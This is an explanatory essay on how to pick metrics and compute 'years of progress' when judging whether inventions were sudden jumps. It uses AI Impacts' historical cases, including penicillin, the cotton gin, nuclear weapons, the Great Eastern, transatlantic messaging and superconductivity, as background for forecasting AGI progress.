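# How to choose a metric when judging whether a discovery or an engineering improvement was a sudden jump

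## What counts as a jump, and why the metric matters

Doctors first gave penicillin, an antibacterial drug, to a patient in 1941. American firms were mass-producing it by 1944, and it quickly became the preferred treatment for syphilis. It is usually credited with the steep fall in the disease during the 1940s, but *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, found no sudden jump in the American records. Deaths and reported cases both fell quickly, though neither was ever more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend.

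A drug can transform the treatment of a disease without abruptly changing a national death rate, because factories have to make it and doctors have to start prescribing it. So whether penicillin was a jump depends partly on what one measures, as it does for most inventions. Judging whether technology advances smoothly or in jumps therefore requires first choosing a metric, meaning a fully specified quantity on which to track progress in some activity over time.

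AI Impacts considered four metrics for syphilis: the number of cases, the number of deaths, the effectiveness of treatment, and its inclusive cost, which counts a patient's time and suffering as well as money. Only deaths had a long earlier trend. The data on cases began in 1941, almost too late to be useful. The researchers guessed that there was no large jump in effectiveness or cost either, but they had little confidence in this because they had looked only briefly. *Penicillin and syphilis* (Grace, 2015), an earlier and quicker search, had found that overall costs might have dropped abruptly. The share of patients offered treatment who went uncured might also have dropped abruptly, since many had abandoned the older drugs partway through.

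### Why researchers look for jumps

AI Impacts studies the future of artificial intelligence, and it became interested in old diseases, ships and cotton because of a dispute about AI. Some people expect gradual, foreseeable progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Others expect one system to arrive suddenly, far ahead of anything before it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that an abrupt advance would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage, and more plausible that the release of a single system is the event that matters. Forecasting when present trends will reach human level makes sense if progress is smooth, but researchers should spend more of their time on warning signs and preparation if it is abrupt.

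People had argued for years about whether AI would progress suddenly, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* that the debate had been disappointing because hardly anyone had changed anyone else's mind. The history of technology offered some outside evidence. If large jumps are rare across technology in general, someone who expects one in AI needs a specific reason to think AI is unusual, and if they are common, a weaker reason will do. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) was an attempt to supply that baseline, which evidence about AI itself could then raise or lower. The group also wanted to know when jumps occur, because some arguments for a jump in AI apply only under particular conditions, such as when progress depends mostly on ideas.

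By its last substantial update, in April 2020, the investigation covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of the pyramids to the ratings of chess programs. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for good examples, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. They then worked through the suggestions for which they could find data, and left around fifty unexamined or unfinished.

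The researchers were looking for jumps, so their sample is far from random, and they treat the frequency they found as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, noted that the process also strongly favoured advances with clear metrics for progress. That seems a bigger problem for anyone interested in discoveries, because people rarely keep figures on something that nobody can yet do. Even so, Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported ten events that had each clearly put some metric more than a century ahead of its trend, and concluded that jumps were more common than Grace had previously thought, though still not very common.

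### Years of progress

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity, or jump, as abrupt progress far above what one would expect from the earlier trend. It measures the size of a jump in years of progress, meaning the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain.

Suppose a speed record has risen by 2 miles per hour every year, and this year's record beats last year's by 52. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 26 years. It took one, so the new record is 25 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, so this one is moderate. To be large, it would have had to beat the old record by at least 202 miles per hour.

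The cut-offs at 10 and 100 are conventions. The unit is more useful, since it allows a comparison between advances with different natural units, such as a bridge and a drug. But it measures how early an advance came, not how much good it did. If the speed record had been climbing by 50 miles per hour a year, a gain of 52 would be unremarkable. Similarly, AI Impacts thinks penicillin was a huge improvement on the arsenic drugs for syphilis but doubts that it was a large jump, because treatments were already improving so quickly. Salvarsan, an arsenic drug that came into use in 1910, was so much better than the earlier mercury treatments that people called it the "magic bullet". Conversely, a modest gain can amount to centuries of progress if there was almost no progress before it.

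A jump also needs a clear trend to depart from. Many different lines pass near three scattered data points, so it isn't surprising if a fourth point misses the best of them by thirty years. For each jump, a researcher therefore judged whether it clearly diverged from a well-established trend, and AI Impacts calls the jumps that did "robust". This is a judgement by eye, but treating every computed jump alike would be worse.

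### One machine, many metrics

Cotton fibres grow around seeds, and a cotton gin is a device for separating the two. People had simple gins by about 500 CE and perhaps much earlier. Most gins pinched the fibre off between rollers until the American inventor Eli Whitney, in 1793, built one with wire teeth that pulled it through a narrow metal grate. Popular accounts treat Whitney's gin as a revolution. A researcher who wanted to check could look for progress in any of these quantities, which AI Impacts gives as examples in its methodology:

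- how much cotton the gin can clean per minute in a laboratory, with everything working perfectly
- how much its users clean per day
- how much they clean per day for each worker
- output per worker again, adjusted for the quality of both the cotton and the workers
- what it costs to produce a dollar's worth of ginned cotton
- how many workers are hurt while ginning
- how widespread gins are
- what cotton is worth

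A cotton gin that runs well on a bench but jams on a plantation will do well on laboratory output and badly on daily output. Joseph Eve's gin of 1788 had a similar problem. It was self-feeding, ran on water, wind or animal power, and needed few workers, but it was expensive and notoriously finicky, and many planters kept using foot-powered gins.

Even the eight items above are not complete specifications. In practice, "cotton ginned per day" means the amount reported in whatever sources a researcher can find, and for the eighteenth century those are mostly second-hand or third-hand claims. A metric also needs to specify length and size. The speed of sending a message, for example, depends on how long the message is. In 1858, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic carried a message of 98 words in 16 hours, when ships took over a week. That was a large gain for a short message, but Grace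 estimates that one of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* collects data on pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. The researchers would have preferred something like the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton, which is roughly what people were trying to improve, but such inclusive metrics are hard to measure. Pounds per person per day leaves out the price of the machine, the skill of the worker, the upkeep of any horses, the injuries and the quality of the fibre. The price of the machine would matter even if all gins cost the same. A gin on which two people clean 200 pounds a day scores 100 pounds per person, the same as one on which one person cleans 100, but a planter with 200 pounds to clean each day would have to buy two of the smaller machines.

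Omissions like these can determine whether an invention counts as a jump. Whitney's gin, for example, damaged the fibre. If a hypothetical new gin doubled the pounds of cotton a worker cleaned in a day, but the rougher fibre sold for 30 per cent less, the value of the day's work would rise by only 40 per cent (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). If both quantities had been growing by 4 per cent a year, the doubling would equal about 18 years of progress and the 40 per cent rise less than 9, so the same machine would be a moderate jump in pounds but no jump in value.

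### Kinds of metric

AI Impacts sorted its metrics both by what they describe and by how close they are to the purpose of the activity.

| Sorted by | Kind | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the metric describes | Technical | A basic physical quantity | Energy of the particles in an accelerator |
| | Product | A good or service that people use | Height of the tallest building |
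| | Industry | A whole industry | Total number of books produced |
| | Societal | Society at large | Deaths from syphilis |
| Nearness to the point of the activity | Feature | One desirable property, well short of the main purpose | Size of a ship |
| | Performance proxy | Roughly the main purpose | Pounds of cotton ginned per person per day |
| | Value proxy | Roughly the overall worth, after costs | Price of books, adjusted for inflation |

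Each metric gets one label from each sorting. For example, the brightness of artificial light is a technical feature, and pounds of cotton ginned per person per day is a product performance proxy.

A large jump in a feature such as size may not bring a similar jump in value. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century British steamship, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it, but it failed as a business. Its holds never filled, it lost money for years, and its owners eventually sold it to a company that used it for laying telegraph cable.

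The labels take some judgement, because they depend on the activity one has in mind. Brightness is only one feature of lamps in general, but it is nearly the whole purpose of a wartime searchlight. Of the 38 metrics, 16 are product features, eight are technical features, six are product performance proxies, and the other eight cover all the remaining combinations. The investigation therefore provides much more evidence about features than about overall value, probably because it is easier to measure a ship than to work out what it cost.

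### Engineering improvements and firsts

The choice of metric also depends on the kind of advance. An engineering improvement is a better result on something people could already do and measure. Atlantic passenger liners, for example, got gradually faster for about eighty years before aircraft overtook them, and each record improved on an earlier one.

A first-of-its-kind capability is one that earlier methods lacked entirely or had only to a negligible degree. Superconductivity is an example. In 1911 physicists found that mercury carries electricity with no resistance below 4.2 kelvin (about −269 °C). This gave the first value for "the highest temperature at which a known material superconducts", and every later record is an improvement on it. AI Impacts' method would count a start from zero as infinitely many years of progress, so the group treats such starts separately from jumps in an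 existing trend.

Many discoveries explain something without letting anyone do anything new, so there is no jump in capability to judge. The contrast between discovery and engineering matters for measurement only when the discovery brings a first-of-its-kind capability.

Other writers make similar distinctions. Korzekwa separates new capabilities and turning points in method, such as flight and the laser, from bigger ships and taller towers, many of which were built mainly because somebody had the means and wanted to. The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *The structure of invention* (2007), sets aside "mere improvement" to study how radically new technologies come about. The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes microinventions from macroinventions. *Innovation as economic history* (Nuvolari 2026) explains that microinventions are small steps that improve or adapt existing techniques,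 while a macroinvention rests on a radical new idea without clear precedent.

Arthur's and Mokyr's tests concern how new the idea is. For choosing a metric, a more useful test is what people could do beforehand, because that determines whether an earlier trend exists. The two kinds of test can give different answers, and neither is easy to apply. In *Patterns of Innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2020) tried to identify the macroinventions among 13,070 English patents from 1700 to 1850. They counted how often contemporary technical and legal publications mentioned each patent, how often modern histories did, and how many biographical dictionaries included the inventor. These counts measure fame, which is at best a rough guide to novelty, and they differed between sources. The flying shuttle of 1733, a celebrated weaving invention, scored surprisingly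 low in the contemporary publications.

Many cases are part discovery and part engineering improvement. Whitney's gin worked on a new principle, but people had cleaned cotton for centuries, so by the test of prior ability it was mostly an engineering improvement. The exception may be short-staple cotton, which was easy to grow inland but hard to process. DocsTeach, a teaching site, calls Whitney's gin the first to clean it, but the historian Angela Lakwete, whose book AI Impacts relied on, writes that most planters were already cleaning it with foot gins. A metric limited to short-staple cotton would begin with Whitney on the first account and have an earlier trend on Lakwete's. Penicillin is also a mixture. It was a new kind of drug, made from a mould, but for a patient with syphilis it was the next treatment after arsenic.

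## Computing the size of a jump in years of earlier progress

When a metric has a record of past values, AI Impacts computes the size of a jump in six steps:

1. Collect the records, meaning the best value known at each date.
2. Choose the shape of the trend up to the last record before the advance, usually a straight line or exponential growth, and the date at which that trend began.
3. Compute the previous rate of progress, which is the average gain per year between the first and last records in that trend.
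4. Divide the new gain by the previous rate, to convert it into years of progress.
5. Subtract the years that passed between the last record and the new one.
6. If at least ten years remain, judge whether the jump is robust.

The arithmetic is mechanical, but the steps before and after it take judgment, and even the records are often uncertain. If a value in 1909 was between 10 and 12, the researchers enter 10, and if an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015. Entering 10 could make the next advance look bigger than it was, so they may add a note if 12 is likely and would change the result. They search for records most thoroughly around a suspected jump, because a missing record just before it could make ordinary progress look sudden.

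### The formula

If progress adds roughly the same amount every year, the trend is linear and the formula is:

jump = (new value − last value) / previous rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that has been rising by 2 units a year. The last record was 600 units, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Equivalently, the old trend would have reached 610 by the date of the new record and would have taken another 95 years to reach 800.

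If progress multiplies the value by roughly the same factor every year, the trend is exponential, and the formula uses logarithms:

jump = (log of new value − log of last value) / previous rate − years elapsed

Here the previous rate is the average yearly rise in the logarithm. Any base works if it is used throughout. Suppose the trend in the example began at 500 units, fifty years before the record of 600. That is an average rise of 2 units a year, or growth of about 0.37 per cent a year. At 0.37 per cent, getting from 600 to 800 takes about 79 years, so the jump is 74 years instead of 95.

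If a linear and an exponential trend pass through the same first and last records of a rising metric, the linear trend always gives a bigger jump, because exponential growth adds more units each year than the year before. AI Impacts uses a linear trend if the records don't curve upward. If the shape is ambiguous, it leans toward an exponential trend, which makes the jump smaller.

### Nuclear weapons

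The choice between a linear and an exponential trend matters most when the new value is far outside the old range, as with nuclear weapons. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. In Grace's rounded figures, relative effectiveness rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945.

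On a linear trend, the previous rate is 1.5 points per thousand years, so the gain of 4,498 points equals about 3 million years of progress. On an exponential trend, going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings of about 500 years each. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11.1 more doublings, or about 5,600 years at that rate. The time between the last chemical record and the bomb is too short to matter here.

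AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) treats progress as exponential and puts the jump at about 7,000 years. In its data, relative effectiveness rises from 0.5 for gunpowder in the year 800 to 1.85 in 1942 for hexanitrobenzene, the most effective chemical explosive it found. On those figures a doubling took about 600 years rather than 500. The paper also tries a linear trend and an exponential one without gunpowder, and neither gives less than 3,000 years. Nuclear weapons were therefore a large jump in relative effectiveness whichever trend is used. But the exact number means very little, because reasonable choices give anything from a few thousand years to a few million.

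The gap has a physical cause. Nuclear reactions typically involve about a hundred thousand times as much energy per unit of mass as chemical ones (Grace, 2015, *What's up with nuclear weapons?*). Even the least energetic nuclear source has about a thousand times the energy per unit of mass of the most energetic chemical one, with nothing in between, so chemists could not have crossed that range gradually by improving on TNT.

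The result looks completely different if the metric is cost. AI Impacts estimated what it cost, in 2014 dollars, to produce the explosive energy of a ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | about $10,500 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1946, cost of making one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1946, including the cost of developing them | $111,000 |

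On these figures, the first nuclear weapons were no cheaper than ordinary explosives and may have been much more expensive, but the evidence is weak. The estimate for making one more bomb rests on an anecdote in which a pilot tells an admiral that the bomb on board cost about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive material, while those for nuclear weapons cover much more. AI Impacts also had no long series of earlier prices, so it could not have computed the size of a jump even from perfect figures for 1946. It concluded that there was no clear progress in cost, let alone a jump.

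Costs probably fell later. An American plan from 2013 for 3,000 weapons implies roughly $400 per ton, although some of those weapons may have been refurbished. But relative effectiveness, or explosive power per unit of mass, also mattered a great deal in 1945 because an aircraft had to carry the bomb.

### The *Great Eastern*

For the *Great Eastern*, the steamship whose commercial failure the previous section described, whether there was a large jump at all depends on the shape of the trend. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so its *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the Royal Navy's largest class of warships. It measures size mainly by "builder's old measurement", an estimate of cargo capacity based on a ship's length and width. The navy's record rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, measured 22,990 tons.

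A civilian ship doesn't belong in a series of warships, but the series still limits how fast the world's largest ships can have been growing. The largest ship in the world was always at least as large as the navy's largest, and in 1855 it was the liner *Persia*, which was only about 4 per cent bigger than the navy's best. The record for all ships therefore started at or above the navy's and finished just above it, so it cannot have grown much faster. Even if the navy owned the world's largest ship in 1637, which would allow the fastest growth between then and the *Persia*, the *Great Eastern* would have been about 390 years early on an exponential trend. This reasoning would fail if somebody had built a much larger ship between 1855 and 1858, but AI Impacts knows of none.

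AI Impacts' own figure comes from the navy's records alone. Those records grew by an average of about 0.43 per cent a year, and at that rate it takes 419 years to get from 3,853 tons to 22,990. Subtracting the three years since 1855 leaves a jump of 416 years. AI Impacts repeated the calculation for displacement, which is a ship's weight, and got 407 years, so the result does not come from shipbuilders' odd way of measuring tonnage.

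However, the navy's ships did not really grow exponentially. Their tonnage rose by about 0.3 per cent a year up to 1804 and by about 0.8 per cent a year from then until 1855. AI Impacts found that a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply toward a vertical line, fits the whole series well:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

The constants c and d are chosen to fit the curve to the data. In this equation, 1/tonnage³ falls by the same amount every year, and when it reaches zero the predicted tonnage is infinite. In 1855 it was about 14.3 years from zero, so the curve predicts infinitely large ships by 1869. The *Great Eastern* was so large that the curve didn't predict a ship of its tonnage until almost the end of those 14.3 years. Three years had passed since the last record, so the jump was 11 years. For displacement, it was 13 years.

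| Shape of the earlier trend | What stays the same each year | Gain in years of progress | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tons added | 1,790 | 1,787 years |
| Exponential | Percentage growth | 419 | 416 years |
| Hyperbolic | Fall in 1/tonnage³ | 14 | 11 years |

The linear row is there only for comparison, since AI Impacts judged that growth was exponential by the 1850s.

On the hyperbola, no ship launched in 1858 could have been much more than 11 years early, however large it was, because the curve predicted ships of any size by 1869. This seems a good reason not to use the hyperbola to look for jumps so close to that date. The objection is weaker for ships launched long before 1869, and the hyperbola may describe those better. The navy's own tonnage records contain eleven jumps of at least ten years when measured against the usual linear and exponential trends, but none when measured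 against the hyperbola. AI Impacts thinks the growth of these ships may have been closer to hyperbolic, though it doesn't know why.

Another way to judge the *Great Eastern* is to see how long other ships took to catch up. In *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent study of the ship, Nuño Sempere found that nobody built a longer one for 41 years. This measure depends on what happened afterwards, including any setbacks, so it isn't a substitute for years of earlier progress. But it requires no assumption about the shape of a trend, and it suggests that the ship was decades ahead of its time. Iron helps explain how the ship could be so large. The longest wooden warships of the period were about 335 feet long and their seams were opening under the strain, while the iron *Great Eastern* was 692 feet long. AI Impacts also partly attributes the jump to poor financial decisions.

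### Slow trends and starting dates

The formula divides by the previous rate, so halving that rate doubles the years of progress in any gain. The record for the tallest structure is an extreme case. It rose from about 5 metres around 10,000 BC to 160 metres in 1311, when Lincoln Cathedral took it, an average of 1.4 centimetres a year. In 1884 the Washington Monument beat the cathedral by about nine metres, which equals 679 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the 573 years that had passed since 1311 leaves 106, so the gain was a large jump by AI Impacts' definition.

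Five years later the Eiffel Tower reached 300 metres, almost 10,000 years early compared with the same slow average. But AI Impacts also measured the tallest freestanding structure at each date, leaving out any that had since fallen or lost height, and on that metric the tower was only 54 years early. Much of the difference arises because the tallest standing structure had been gaining about 2.2 metres a year since 1874, more than a hundred times the average rate for the all-time record.

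The previous rate also depends on when the trend is taken to begin. AI Impacts measured the navy's growth from 1637, but starting in 1804 would cut the *Great Eastern*'s jump on an exponential trend from 416 years to about 210, which is still large. The starting date can determine whether a smaller jump appears at all. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* found no jump of more than ten years when it fitted one linear trend to the whole record, but found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years after dividing the record into several trends. The record was rising by only 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before the first jet-propelled cars and by 164 soon afterwards, so the main change was in the rate of progress, whichever trend is used. The jet cars look less remarkable against the longer trend because the average rate since the beginning was well above 1.8.

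To limit this freedom, the researchers determine the trend at each record using only the records up to that point. They usually start a new, faster trend after two jumps in a row, but not after one. The choice of two is arbitrary, but they need some rule for when to update the rate. Without one, a lasting increase in the speed of progress would be counted as an endless series of jumps, while updating the rate after every jump could let one freak result make all later progress look slow.

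### Long pauses and short records

Because the calculation subtracts the years that have passed, catching up to the old trend after a period of stagnation doesn't count as a jump. Suppose a metric has been rising by 2 units a year, then stays still for a century, and then gains 200 units in a day. The gain equals 100 years of progress and 100 years have passed, so the jump is zero. A result of zero means that the new value is on the old trend, even if the change was sudden. In this example, people would still have had to cope with a century of progress in one day.

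AI Impacts also won't compute a jump unless there are at least two earlier records, because a single record gives no previous rate of progress. A first-of-its-kind capability often has no earlier records, so it lacks even a last value to compare against. Two records are barely enough, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so they don't show how much the metric normally varies.

A jump can look misleadingly large in years if few people had been trying to make progress before it. Christopher Columbus's second voyage to America, in 1493, averaged 5.8 knots, which AI Impacts calculated was 1,465 years ahead of the trend in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. That trend consisted of only two crossings, one from around the year 1000 and Columbus's first voyage in 1492. Hardly anyone had tried to cross the Atlantic in between, so the slow rate of progress is weak evidence of how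 fast a ship could have gone.

### Deciding which jumps are robust

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years but considered only 20 of them robust, and Columbus's second voyage was not one of the 20. A bigger jump is more likely to stand out from a messy trend, but even a very large jump may not be robust. In 1943, argon flashes, which are extremely bright flashes made with explosives, were about 1,000 years ahead of the trend in the intensity of artificial light. Grace did not count this jump as robust because there were only a few earlier records, spread over more than two thousand years.

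In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised the airspeed record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. The record had been rising by about 16 miles per hour a year since 1903, so the jump equaled only 19 years of earlier progress. It still counted as robust because about sixty earlier values established the trend.

An advance that comes soon after another jump is also hard to judge. The Pyramid of Djoser, built in about 2650 BC, was 62.5 metres tall when the previous record was 13 metres. The Meidum Pyramid, built about forty years later, was taller still and more than 1,000 years ahead of the calculated trend. Grace counted only the Pyramid of Djoser as a robust jump, because it was unclear what to expect after such a large one.

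A statistical test could replace some of this judgement by measuring how far earlier records usually strayed from the trend, but many of the series are probably too short for that. Researchers also use judgement in deciding which records to trust, what shape the trend has and when it began. They generally don't search for curves that fit better than a line or an exponential. Someone who tries enough curves can usually find one that passes smoothly through any jump, so this restriction seems reasonable despite the example of the navy's ships.

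Grace, who made the final judgements about robustness, expected more careful work to correct many details. That work might also add or remove one or two of the ten events that produced large robust jumps, but Grace would have been surprised by a change of more than three.

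## What to do when a capability has no earlier trend

The formula for years of progress needs a last value and a previous rate. A first-of-its-kind capability may have neither, and even a long record of failure doesn't provide a usable rate. Suppose people have tried some test every ten years for a century and always scored zero, and then an inventor builds a machine that scores 100. The previous rate is zero points a year, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

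People tend to call such a jump infinite because its size in years of earlier progress grows without limit as the earlier rate approaches zero. At 0.1 points a year, a gain of 100 points equals 1,000 years of progress, and at 0.001 points a year it equals 100,000. An exponential trend doesn't work either, because it requires the logarithm of the last value, and zero has no logarithm.

Replacing the zero with a small positive number doesn't help much, because the size of the jump then depends on a made-up number. Suppose a researcher borrows a growth rate of 2 per cent a year from similar machines. Reaching 100 takes 233 years of progress if the researcher enters 1 for the last value, and 581 years if the researcher enters 0.001.

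When a capability has no earlier trend, the size of the jump may be infinite or undefined on one metric but ordinary and finite on another. For example, the speed of electrical messages across the Atlantic has no values before the cable of 1858, but the speed of messages sent by any means has values going back centuries.

### Zero, missing or merely poor

It helps to check first whether the earlier value really was zero, because many zeros come from a cut-off in the metric. During the First World War, the German army shelled Paris from 75 miles away with the Paris Gun. If the metric is whether a gun can hit a city 75 miles away, perhaps every earlier gun scores zero. But the shell also rose about 25 miles, and Grace found an earlier record of about one mile for altitude reached by artificial means. Measured by altitude, the Paris Gun was therefore a large, robust jump with a definite size.

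A missing value is also different from zero. Before 1911 nobody knew of any superconductor, so the highest known superconducting temperature had no value. Entering zero kelvin for those years would be a mistake, because it would mean that someone knew of a material that superconducted only at absolute zero.

If the earlier value was poor but positive, the usual calculation may work, or a related series may at least put bounds on the answer, as the Royal Navy's ships did for the *Great Eastern*. Otherwise, the researcher has to change the metric, trace the technology through its earlier, less useful stages, or do without a number.

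### Measuring a task that older methods could do

Nobody could telegraph across the Atlantic before 1858, but people had long sent letters by ship. A researcher who measures how quickly a message crosses the ocean can put cables and ships in the same series. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* does this for a 140-character message and finds that the 1858 cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend.

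They chose 140 characters "somewhat arbitrarily", and the choice matters because a ship carries a long letter as quickly as a short one, while a telegraph operator has to send each word. Queen Victoria's message of 98 words took 16 hours, or about six words an hour. A steamship travelling at the record speed of 14 knots needed about nine days, or 216 hours. If the cable had always worked at the rate of the Queen's message, the comparison would have been:

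| Length of message | Time by cable | Time by ship | Faster method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words (about 140 characters) | 4 hours | 216 hours | Cable, by 53 times |
| 98 words | 16 hours | 216 hours | Cable, by 13.5 times |
| 1,000 words | 163 hours | 216 hours | Cable, by 1.3 times |
| 2,000 words | 327 hours | 216 hours | Ship, by 1.5 times |

The cable and the ship take the same time to deliver a message when its length equals the cable's words per hour multiplied by the number of hours the ship takes. Here that is about 1,300 words, close to Grace's estimate of 1,400.

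Even the break-even length is uncertain, because the cable's rate varied widely. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours. At that rate, the cable would have been faster than a ship for messages of up to about 3,200 words. The same article says the official first message, which it quotes as 14 words long, took about 17 hours. If that is right, the break-even length at that slower rate was under 200 words.

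A researcher can justify a particular message length by looking at what people wanted to send. A merchant asking for the price of cotton needs only a few words, so a short message is a sensible test for commercial news, though not for a long contract. Reporting results for several lengths is safer than relying on one.

The choice of route also affects whether a metric shows a jump. France and other countries used the semaphore telegraph, a chain of signalling towers within sight of each other, before Samuel Morse sent a telegraph message between Baltimore and Washington in 1844. Neither method could cross the ocean at the time, so the transatlantic series excluded both, and AI Impacts expected such a narrow metric to make a jump more likely. On a broader metric, such as the fastest message over any route, the 1858 cable would probably not have set a record, because telegraphs already worked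 on land.

A broader measure, the bandwidth-distance product, gives a very different result. It multiplies the amount of information a system can carry per second by the distance it can carry it. *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) found no jump of more than ten years in this product between 1840 and 2015, a period that includes the first Atlantic cables. Researchers at AI Impacts have since found errors in the work, but think these probably don't affect the conclusion.

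None of these metrics measures reliability. The 1858 cable failed after about six weeks, and ships were again the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic until a lasting cable opened in 1866. The best speed ever achieved would stay at its 1858 level for those eight years, while the time an ordinary message took each year would improve briefly and then worsen again.

Comparing old and new technologies on a task both can perform produces a number, but the number applies only to that task. "The telegraph was a jump of 2,085 years" is misleading unless the sentence also says that the task was sending a 140-character message across the Atlantic.

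### Following a technology before it enters the record

Some technologies improve for years without appearing in the relevant record because they haven't reached a necessary threshold on another dimension. For example, an aircraft could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until it could fly about 1,600 miles without landing.

The Wright brothers' first powered aircraft, the Wright Flyer of 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Grace estimates that if the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships, which is too little to count as a jump. Even that lead comes from comparing a momentary top speed with an average over thousands of miles, and on a fair comparison the Flyer was probably not ahead at all.

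By the time aircraft had the range to cross the Atlantic, they were much faster than ships. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across it in June 1919, in a modified bomber, averaging 106 knots (122 miles per hour). AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* calculated that this was a jump of 351 years.

A rough reconstruction shows how the delay produced such a large number. The liners' record was about 26 knots in 1909, so the 1919 flight, at 106 knots, was 80 knots faster. If that gain equals 361 years of progress (351 plus the ten since 1909), ships were gaining about 0.22 knots a year, assuming a linear trend. Aircraft went from 26 knots in 1903 to 106 in 1919, gaining about 5 knots a year. Each year that they lacked the range to cross, they gained the equivalent of about 23 years of progress in ships. If they had been able to cross in 1911,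 at perhaps 66 knots, the jump would have been about 180 years.

These were different aircraft, and neither trend was perfectly straight, so the figures for individual years are only illustrative. But they show how two fairly smooth trends can produce a sudden jump when a record switches from one to the other. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, which covers only aircraft, from 1903 to 1976, the only jump of more than ten years is a 19-year jump by the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956.

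Alcock and Brown passed the threshold for a non-stop flight across the Atlantic. A few weeks earlier, another crew had crossed by air in several stages. Their longest stage covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days, so a liner would have been faster. The first crossing by air was therefore a new capability that did not improve the speed record.

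Long-range missiles also had to pass a threshold of distance, but for them distance and speed are linked by physics. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to be travelling fast enough at the start to reach its target, like a thrown ball. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest possible range is:

range = (launch speed)² / g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second, and the missile achieves this range when launched at 45 degrees. A range of 1,600 miles requires a launch speed of about 5 kilometres per second. The horizontal part of that speed is about 6,900 knots, close to Grace's figure of about 7,000. So a missile with enough range to cross the Atlantic must cross it very fast.

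The Soviet R-7 became the first successful intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. Grace estimates that ICBMs cut the minimum time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the R-7's speed at roughly 10,000 knots and the jump at about 500 years. The researchers were unsure of the speed but confident that the jump was at least 100 years. For a smaller jump, the missile's horizontal speed would have to have been below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down after less than 300 kilometres.

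Someone following both technologies could have predicted this jump. Grace points out that rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, and that the speed needed to cross an ocean was far above the existing record. Under those two conditions, the first missile to cross had to produce a large jump. If aircraft had improved as quickly as rockets, they might already have been flying as fast as an ICBM when the first one crossed, and it need not have produced a large jump.

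The aircraft jump of 1919 would have been harder to predict. An observer in 1910 could have seen that aircraft were gaining on ships, but no simple law connects an aircraft's speed with its range. The size of the jump depended on when somebody built an aircraft with enough range and tried the crossing. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for a crossing but suspended it during the First World War, and several teams prepared to compete as soon as the war ended.

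Tracking a technology below its threshold requires records from when it was of little use, and often nobody kept any. It also risks hindsight bias, because a researcher today knows that aircraft were the technology to watch. Even when this tracking explains a jump, the jump still matters to people who care about the final result. Even if rockets improved smoothly, the warning time before an attack fell from hours to minutes. Grace leaves open how common this pattern is.

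### Leaving the size undefined

When there is no older method to compare and no record of the technology's early stages, a researcher can report the size of the jump as undefined and describe the change in words. The description should cover what people could do before and after, under what conditions and at what cost, and how soon others could do the same. For superconductivity, the researcher might write that physicists went from knowing of no superconductors to knowing of one, which worked only below 4.2 kelvin.

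A first success can start a trend that later advances can be measured against. By the 1980s, there were enough records for superconducting temperatures to establish an earlier rate of progress, so Grace could show that the discovery of a compound that superconducts above 90 kelvin was a large, robust jump.

A description can be valuable even when a number is available. In 1986, physicists discovered superconductivity at around 30 kelvin in a ceramic. The result was 26 years ahead of the trend, but Grace did not count the jump as robust because the earlier trend was uneven. The discovery still won a Nobel Prize. Physicists had expected superconductors to be metals and alloys, and they thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. The 26-year figure measures only the departure from past temperatures. A researcher can measure the departure from experts' expectations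 separately if someone recorded forecasts.

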